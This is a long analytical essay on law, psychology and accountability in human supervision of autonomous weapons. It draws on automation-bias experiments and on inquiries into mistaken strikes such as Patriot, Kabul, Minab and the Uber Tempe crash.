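In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to the formula for how many drones one person can supervise. A drone may wait because its supervisor is busy with another one, needs time to understand its situation again, or has not noticed that it needs help. In their simulation, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67 per cent. When the drones were highly automated and the person stepped in only for exceptions, the number still fell by 36 per cent, mainly because people did not notice in time that a drone needed help.

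Field exercises have shown that one person can direct a large swarm, but this is much easier than checking a hundred separate choices of target within 15 seconds each. In 2023 Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues reported that one person had supervised more than 100 drones and ground robots in exercises for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The person's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions succeeded. The person gave tasks to groups of robots and left the details to software.

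No treaty limits how many weapons one person may supervise. The commander chooses the number, and a court could ask whether a lower number was feasible. If the army is short of supervisors, it can stagger the launches. It can also program the munitions so that only one can begin an attack at a time, which prevents simultaneous alerts even in a large group.

### When the link fails

People can set a weapon to circle, fly home or destroy itself when its link fails, but no preset is always safe. A munition that circles too long may run out of fuel over a village. Jenks and Liivoja infer from the duty of constant care that an uncrewed aircraft should not crash into civilian property when its link fails, so even an unarmed drone needs a safe preset.

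Under the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms were not to select and engage any target that an operator had not already chosen. The rule did not apply to fully autonomous weapons, but it shows that the Pentagon considered such a preset limit practicable.

For weapons that do not let the user intervene, the ICRC calls for an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, with self-deactivation as a backup. Its wording closely follows a 1996 protocol on landmines, which also do not let the user intervene. Under that protocol, at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that an army leaves outside marked and guarded areas must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. A loitering munition needs a limit in minutes or hours. Even if that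 limit works perfectly, the munition can hit a bus before it expires, and the ICRC warns that these features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions.

Launching an autonomous weapon where communications are known to be jammed may be lawful, depending largely on how much the plan relied on the supervisor. Boulanin and colleagues note that autonomous weapons can work where communications are impossible, which is one reason armies want them.

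In the earlier mission with 40 buses, a supervisor who catches three mistakes out of four keeps the expected number of wrong strikes down to 0.1. That number rises to about 0.25 if jamming blocks the link for half of the mission, and to 0.4 if it blocks the link throughout. Planners who know about the jammer must judge the attack by the figure that accounts for the jamming. If they would have rejected a mission with that risk, they cannot lawfully approve this one by counting on a veto they know will not work.

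The smaller mission, with two buses and no supervisor, had an expected 0.02 wrong strikes, and jamming would not change that. An army that knows about the jamming can therefore often choose tighter limits. It may also be able to attack the jammer first, relay the signal through another aircraft or use a different weapon. If any of these options is feasible and the army launches the large mission anyway, it probably breaches its duty to take precautions. On the ICRC's stricter view, the large mission may be unlawful even with a good link. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user sends a weapon after troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

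If enemy jamming cuts the link to the weapon, the attacker cannot blame the enemy for the resulting harm, because jamming is normally a legitimate defence. The ICRC expects users to consider enemy countermeasures before launch, including attempts to deceive the sensors. An army whose enemy is known to have jammers can hardly claim that it did not foresee losing the link. It should also make sure that the supervisor can tell when the link is lost, because a frozen picture of an empty road may reassure a supervisor who no longer has any control.

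### Changing shifts and keeping records

A munition that flies for nine hours may outlast its supervisor's shift. Suppose a supervisor vetoes an attack on a bus at 13:50 and goes home at 14:00 without telling anyone. At 14:05 the munition selects another bus, and the new supervisor, who has no reason to distrust the software, lets the attack continue. The new supervisor may be blameless, but the state knew about the software's mistake through the first supervisor.

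No treaty describes how to hand over a weapon in flight. But the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says that everyone involved in an operation must fulfil the duty of constant care, and a commander who arranges no handover makes that very difficult. Norway's military manual, which Sari cites, requires forces that lose sight of a person they intend to attack to identify that person again. By comparison, a supervisor who has just taken over has never seen the target at all. The outgoing supervisor should therefore explain which attacks they vetoed and why, what faults they noticed, whether the link has been reliable and where civilians are moving. With a 15-second window, the two supervisors need to overlap, or the munitions need to circle while one replaces the other.

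Existing treaties do not expressly require an army to keep a log of what an autonomous weapon does. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to report breaches of the law. A mistake that a supervisor catches in time is not a breach, but it is still evidence about the software. If supervisors catch three out of four mistakes, an army that counts only wrong strikes will miss three-quarters of them.

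A useful log would record the sensor data, the software's classification, and the times at which the alert appeared, the supervisor gave the order and the munition acknowledged it. Investigators could then tell whether a delay came from the supervisor or the communications link. The log would also protect a supervisor from blame if the right order never reached the munition. To prevent the next mistake, however, someone has to read the log and warn every unit that uses the same software.

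### After the first error

At Grdelica, the aircraft circled back after its first bomb had hit the train, and the crew aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge. The train had slid forward, and the second bomb hit it too. Because the crew now knew about the train, the prosecutor's committee disagreed about whether they had been reckless in this second attack. It still agreed not to recommend an investigation.

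In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft attacking the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood around a school. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions, although it did not find that Eritrea had meant to hit the neighbourhood. It also criticised Eritrea for not taking appropriate action afterwards to prevent a recurrence. Eritrea had not joined the Protocol, so the Commission applied the precautions as customary law.

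These cases suggest that an error does not make past attacks unlawful but does change what the army must do next. Governments sometimes react quickly. According to Human Rights Watch, the White House restricted the use of cluster bombs in the Kosovo war after one malfunctioned in an attack on the airfield at Niš on 7 May 1999. The organisation later criticised the United States for continuing to attack Iraqi leaders in Iraq in 2003 using imprecise coordinates from satellite phones, although the strikes kept missing them and killing civilians. It argued that persisting with a method that repeatedly failed could be a failure to take all feasible precautions.

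No rule specifies how many errors oblige a commander to ground a weapon. One may be enough, depending on when it happens. Suppose that tests put the rate of wrong strikes at one in 1,000. The chance of at least one error in the first ten strikes is only about 1 per cent, so an error that early strongly suggests that the tests did not match real conditions. Over 1,000 strikes, the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent, so a single error by then would not be surprising.

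The commander can combine this with earlier doubts. Suppose that, before the first strike, engineers saw a 5 per cent chance that field conditions would raise the error rate to one in ten. The munition then makes nine correct strikes and one wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the higher rate applies is now:

(0.05 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.999⁹ × 0.001) ≈ 0.67

Before the weapon killed a bus driver, there was only a remote possibility that it hit the wrong target one time in ten. That is now the more likely explanation, so a commander who carries on as before is probably using a weapon with that error rate. A vetoed attack is much the same evidence, since the software made the same mistake even though nobody died.

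Whether the commander must ground every munition also depends on the consequences of grounding them. Attacks on trucks can usually wait a day while engineers look for the cause of an error. The crew of a ship under missile attack cannot simply switch off their only defence, though they may be able to operate it manually. If the engineers find that snow caused the error, the commander can continue using the munition in dry weather. Until they know the cause, it is safest to ground all munitions that run the same software in similar conditions.

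Some of those munitions may already be in the air. Article 57(2)(b) does not clearly require the commander to recall them, because one wrong strike does not make it apparent that the others are about to hit civilians. The duty of constant care is broader, and ordering munitions to circle usually has little downside. If jamming prevents the commander from reaching them, they will keep following instructions given before anyone knew about the fault.

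## Whether supervisors notice and stop errors in practice

In the earlier example of a munition searching an area where 40 buses pass, the supervisor caught three out of four of the software's mistakes. Armies rarely, if ever, publish such figures. But psychologists have measured people on similar tasks since the 1940s, and official inquiries have reconstructed several mistaken strikes in detail. Both kinds of evidence suggest that real supervisors may catch a smaller share.

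### Loss of vigilance and automation bias

People who watch for something rare become worse at noticing it, often within half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, to study lapses among radar operators, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in even steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about one in six of these jumps during the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

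People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when they aren't tired. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. If the munition mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, a supervisor who never checks the picture because no alert was raised makes an error of omission. A supervisor who sees something that looks like a bus but trusts the software's label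 makes an error of commission.

Improving a weapon's software can make its supervisor less likely to catch the mistakes that remain. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An army therefore cannot assume that the supervisor's performance will stay the same. Suppose engineers halve the munition's error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the supervisor, who now hardly ever sees a mistake, misses 40 per cent of them instead of 25 per cent. The expected number of wrong strikes per mission falls from 0.1 to 0.08, whereas it would have fallen to 0.05 if the supervisor had still missed only 25 per cent.

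People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, so teaching supervisors to distrust their screens would not be enough. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655. They write that its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. Saxon, however, partly blames the display.

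### Early experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that pointed out events on the gauges. Students with the aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97 per cent. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

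Professionals made similar mistakes. Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed that it was running normally.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people manage one, two or four simulated drones. The participants sometimes controlled everything themselves, sometimes had to approve the computer's proposals, and sometimes could only veto them. Requiring approval had clear advantages over both manual control and veto power. The sample was very small, but the result supports the common-sense view that people stay more involved when they must approve proposals than when they can only veto them.

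Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel, who had to redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with smaller numbers. This does not show that a smaller number, such as 12, would be safe for a supervisor with a veto, because the participants were assigning missiles to targets and did not have to notice when a missile had chosen the wrong one.

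### Nine countries and a military academy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and said whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

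Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

This is weak evidence about trained crews. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. In practice rounds without time pressure, the participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by accepting advice.

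Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the researchers estimated that wrong AI advice led cadets to change their answer 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. (Their lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, also count rounds in which the AI was right.)

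Even the higher percentages probably understate how often wrong advice misleads people. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, but the number of rounds in the analysis suggests that it includes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. If participants' first answers were right as often as they were during practice, wrong advice changed about 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the civilians'.

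The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing and training", and after 4.6 per cent from one that was still being tested. The civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets' response is encouraging if the army tells its supervisors the truth about the software, but a misleading description could make good supervisors less careful.

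Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, had more experience with AI than the civilians and took the test three years later. They were also not tired, and no one would die if they were wrong. Most importantly for a veto, the experiment did not measure errors of omission. Every participant had to make a judgment before seeing the AI's, whereas a supervisor usually sees the software's choice first and can let the strike proceed by doing nothing.

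Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much worse results in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their 558 participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to decide from memory whether an unmarked picture showed an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire a missile. A robot gave them random advice. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgment in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

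One likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could check the AI's advice against the picture, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check it against. If so, showing supervisors a clear picture may protect the people on a bus as much as training supervisors well does.

Studies of other professions give mixed evidence on whether expertise protects against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task, while the three that gave experts realistic work found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. But Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a large effect when they tested 27 radiologists on mammograms. Very experienced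 radiologists classified 82 per cent correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

The table applies some of these miss rates to the mission with 40 buses, in which the software makes 0.4 mistakes on average.

| People and task | Mistakes they missed | Expected wrong strikes per mission |
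|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the example | 25% | 0.10 |
| Cadets given wrong advice (Kahn and colleagues) | 8% | 0.03 |
| People searching for rare objects (Wolfe and colleagues) | 30% | 0.12 |
| Students whose aid failed to mention an event (Skitka and colleagues) | 41% | 0.16 |
| Very experienced radiologists given wrong advice (Dratsch and colleagues) | 54% | 0.22 |

None of these people was supervising a weapon, so no row can be used to forecast how weapon supervisors would perform. The highest figure is about seven times the lowest, and a commander who has not tested supervisors on the actual weapon has little basis for deciding which figure to expect.

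### What inquiries found between 2003 and 2024

Unlike experiments, inquiries into real strikes concern trained crews under real pressure, but they cover only cases that went wrong. The Patriot is the only weapon discussed here that engaged a target automatically. In the strikes in Uruzgan, Kabul and Gaza, people chose the targets and fired, so those cases are evidence of how people interpret a screen, not of how they supervise an autonomous weapon.

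On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew saw only a symbol coming towards them, and the battery's electronic identification request got no reply. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and they shot the aircraft down. Their main communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have warned them. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

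The automatic engagement happened on 2 April. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a false missile track appeared and headquarters ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and destroyed the American F/A-18. The crew or headquarters could have prevented this by changing the mode beforehand, but they had practically no time to intervene once the launchers were ready.

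The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, if the computer mistook only one aircraft in 4,000 for a missile, about half its missile alerts would be false. Horowitz and Kahn likewise attribute the accidents partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. No crew member is known to have been prosecuted.

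Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces landed by helicopter in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. A gunship and a convoy of three vehicles that looked unarmed were soon in the same area, and a Predator drone crew in Nevada watched the convoy on video. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the gunship's commander warned at 5:31 a.m. that fuel would force it to leave within about five minutes unless it had a fire mission. The Predator crew kept watching for more than three hours after that. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children, but the crew doubted them. Helicopters then attacked the convoy. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

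The military investigator found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The report also blamed failures at two command posts, according to Stars and Stripes. The crew could have passed on the doubts, and the ground commander or the command posts could have called off the attack. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, punished six officers. Four received career-damaging reprimands, according to the Associated Press' *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths*.

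On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone strike in the city killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, including seven children. The drone's operators had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook the water containers he was loading for explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that the video showed a child in the target area two minutes before the launch, but said this was easy to miss in real time. The crew or the officer in charge of the strike could have called it off in those two minutes.

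Said blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone fired on three cars belonging to the food charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza and killed seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated its route with the Israeli military, but the details had not reached the people conducting the strike. They believed gunmen had joined the convoy. According to the military's inquiry, the drone's camera could not show the charity's logos on the car roofs in the dark, and someone mistook a bag for a gun.

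The drone hit the cars one after another over about four minutes. Survivors moved from the first car to the second before the next missile hit. Officers therefore had time to reconsider after the first strike, even if they had none before it. The inquiry found serious violations of the army's procedures. The military dismissed a major and a reserve colonel and reprimanded three senior commanders.

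Lack of time explains the Patriot cases much better than the others. The crew in Uruzgan and the operators in Kabul had hours, but both started out believing they were watching an enemy. An autonomous weapon could give its supervisor a similar belief from the start by labelling a picture of a bus "troop carrier".

### Targeting software in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and reportedly killed more than 120 children. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a target people have chosen, but the American military had used AI to help draw up its list of targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program, to identify the most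 important targets and help choose weapons.

The clearest official finding is from a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective, according to Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. The mission is not a court, and a prosecutor would still have to prove an individual's state of mind.

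The American government has admitted less. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose. The mission received no reply to its questions. The Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reported on 17 September that the administration had still not released the Pentagon's findings.

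Most of what is known about that investigation comes from leaks. Just Security cites reports that a preliminary inquiry blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to a naval base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which reported that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a tool not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that senior officials also bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to three sources who spoke to CNN.

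Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. According to Lawfare, bad data fed into a target-selection system probably led to the strike, but the institution is still responsible. Officials have not published any finding that Maven selected the school or that a reviewer deferred to it, so the strike is not a proven case of automation bias.

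Even an attentive reviewer cannot notice something that is not on the screen. Semafor reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but reviewers who saw only the outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. A human check of the software's choice is worth much less if the person and the software depend on the same database.

The pace may have made matters worse. The Decoder reports that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Kahn and colleagues write that an American army unit had earlier used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If a proper check against fresh images takes half an hour, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours. That is 25 hours each for a team of 20, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. On those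 assumptions, a large military preparing a campaign could have done the checks if it had kept enough analysts.

There is some evidence that it had not. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The Pentagon also had warnings about the software. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and fewer than 30 per cent in bad conditions, while human analysts correctly identified 84 per cent. Those figures are too old to describe the system the military used in 2026, but they were available before the war and so bear on what planners should have known.

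### Who is to blame for a predictable lapse

An army can no longer call a supervisor's failure of attention unforeseeable, given decades of research, the Defense Science Board's report on Patriot and its own exercises. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had also endorsed a political declaration on military AI under which, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should train personnel "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Although the declaration is not binding, a government that endorsed it would find it hard to convince a court applying the *Osman* test that it did not know about the problem.

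How often supervisors miss errors also affects whether the attack is lawful. Planners cannot count on a veto that they know will often fail, whether because the link is jammed or because supervisors miss errors. Suppose supervisors missed half the errors in trials under similar conditions. Planners who still assume that supervisors will catch three-quarters have not done everything feasible to protect civilians if they could have used a smaller search area or taken another precaution.

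The same evidence may help the supervisor. Negligence is not enough for a war crime under the treaties discussed earlier, but a supervisor can still face military discipline or a charge under national law. Either usually depends on whether the supervisor was less careful than a reasonable person in that job would have been. If 40 out of 100 competent supervisors miss the same error in a trial, it is hard to say that one who missed it in combat was careless. The fault more plausibly lies with whoever assigned one person too many screens to watch for too long.

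That defence would not cover a supervisor who left the room, or who understood a warning and ignored it, because good task design does not usually have to allow for such conduct. A tired supervisor who overlooks a two-second alert has a much better excuse than the Predator crew in Uruzgan, who noticed the reports of children and then disputed them.

A miss rate alone does not prove that an army breached its duty, because every human task has a known error rate. A hospital, for example, is not automatically at fault whenever a surgeon makes a mistake. The claimant also needs to show that the army could reasonably have reduced the rate or guarded against its consequences. But a hospital that made one surgeon operate on three patients at once could not easily defend itself by citing the normal error rate.

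A supervisor may trust software more than its accuracy warrants because the army's standard procedures require it. Kahn and colleagues trace the resulting errors to decisions made higher up, not to the supervisor's bias.

Blaming the organisation risks blaming nobody. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon identified failures in the process and punished no one, while Israel dismissed officers after the World Central Kitchen strikes. Punishment can also improve attention to some extent. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, people made fewer automation-related errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is a good reason to hold both supervisors and the officers who set their workload accountable, supervisors for how carefully they work, but it does little to justify punishing a supervisor for an error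 that almost anyone would have made.

### Which remedies have worked in tests

Skitka and colleagues found in a further experiment that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This seriously limits the value of such teaching for a supervisor whose only power is a veto. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience a computer aid's failures during training, and those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. Showing supervisors recordings of a munition's past mistakes would therefore probably help more than a lecture on bias.

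The same experiment by Skitka and colleagues found that pairs made as many of both kinds of error as people working alone, so adding another supervisor may not help. Two people looking at the same label may reassure each other. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended a more promising safeguard, a separate team to challenge the belief that the target is hostile. Analysts who saw children in Uruzgan were in effect doing this, but they had no power to stop the attack.

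Giving each person fewer machines makes simultaneous alerts less likely, and the Navy experiment supports some limit. But a limit does not prevent boredom. Cummings and colleagues (2013) had 30 people supervise simulated drones for four hours with very little to do, and the participants were distracted for much of that time. A supervisor with one munition and no alerts may be less attentive than one with three. Shorter shifts address boredom better than fewer machines do.

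Forced delays have mixed support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an online experiment in which 199 people made choices about healthy meals with advice from an AI. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, some had to decide for themselves before seeing it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, although people liked the designs less. A 30-second delay is twice as long as the 15-second intervention window in the earlier example, so it would work only if the munition circled in the meantime.

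A delay is most valuable when new information is likely to arrive. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because its changing flight path would probably have corrected the computer's classification. Several more minutes would have done little for the convoy in Uruzgan unless someone had used them to question the crew's belief. When there is time, requiring the supervisor to classify the vehicle before seeing the software's label may therefore be better than a pause alone. The West Point experiment required this, which may be one reason its cadets did comparatively well.

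Automated checks can also help if they use independent data. Some targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. That could have flagged the school in Minab, since a fair amount of information about it was public. It would help less with a moving bus, because maps don't show one.

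Airports insert fictitious images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they miss. Armies could test supervisors in a similar way. A weapon's software could occasionally show its supervisor a recorded targeting mistake, without affecting the real munition, and reveal afterwards that it was a test. The army would have to make sure that nobody dismissed a real mistake, such as an attack on a bus, as another test, perhaps by treating every veto as real until the munition had broken off its attack. A commander would then know roughly what share of mistakes each supervisor catches after one hour and after six, and could set shift lengths accordingly.

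## Supervisors of police robots and driverless vehicles

No court is known to have tried the supervisor of an autonomous weapon. But civilian courts and regulators have had to decide who is responsible for a death involving a self-driving car that someone was supposed to be watching. Some countries have since written the supervisor's duties into statute.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software went wrong.

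The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the driver take over. Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

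The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the rest. With that system disabled, the car would hit someone in such an emergency unless Vasquez intervened, so her position was much like that of a weapon's supervisor with a veto.

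Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez's lawyers said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

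Uber had made her job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried one person to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber still knew that some drivers broke its rule against using phones, because it caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

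The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's light regulation and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. A finding of probable cause does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages over the accident.

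The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In a March 2019 letter, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, and she wrote eight months before the accident investigators finished. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". The prosecutors' remaining inquiry therefore concerned what Vasquez ought to have known, even though Uber's managers had better evidence that drivers were not watching.

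In September 2020 the original office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, a more serious fault than the negligence in the original charge, but carries a lighter penalty. Plea bargains often produce such mismatches, so her plea is weak evidence of whether looking at a phone was reckless or negligent.

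The plea also meant no jury decided how much attention the law can expect of a safety driver. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. According to the NTSB's figures, Vasquez would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching the road. It is less clear how long anyone can keep watching the road while a machine drives.

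### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the blame for an accident involving an automated system can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

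One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indirect one was misleading. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots reacted wrongly. News reports focused on their mistakes, though two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand.

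Elish also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave at least six patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame went to the manufacturer. She suggests this was because the facts came out slowly, after months of inquiry, and because the technicians had no way to know that the machine had malfunctioned. An operator is more likely to be blamed if the accident is immediately famous and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

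The Tempe crash fits that description. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she might seek charges against the driver. Elish, writing before the final NTSB report, questioned whether it was reasonable to give anyone the safety driver's role.

One obvious reply is that Vasquez had accepted a defined duty. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including on a closed course with dummies that stepped into the road, and had told her to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. The prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." The defence answered that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car.

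The reply is sound about Vasquez's own guilt. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had a clear view and a working brake, and nobody designing the job should have to assume that the driver will watch television. But the reply does not excuse Uber. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is related to automation bias, and a company that knows of such an effect has its own duty to guard against it. Prosecutors could have concluded that both were at fault, but they charged only Vasquez, who had the least power to change how Uber ran its tests.

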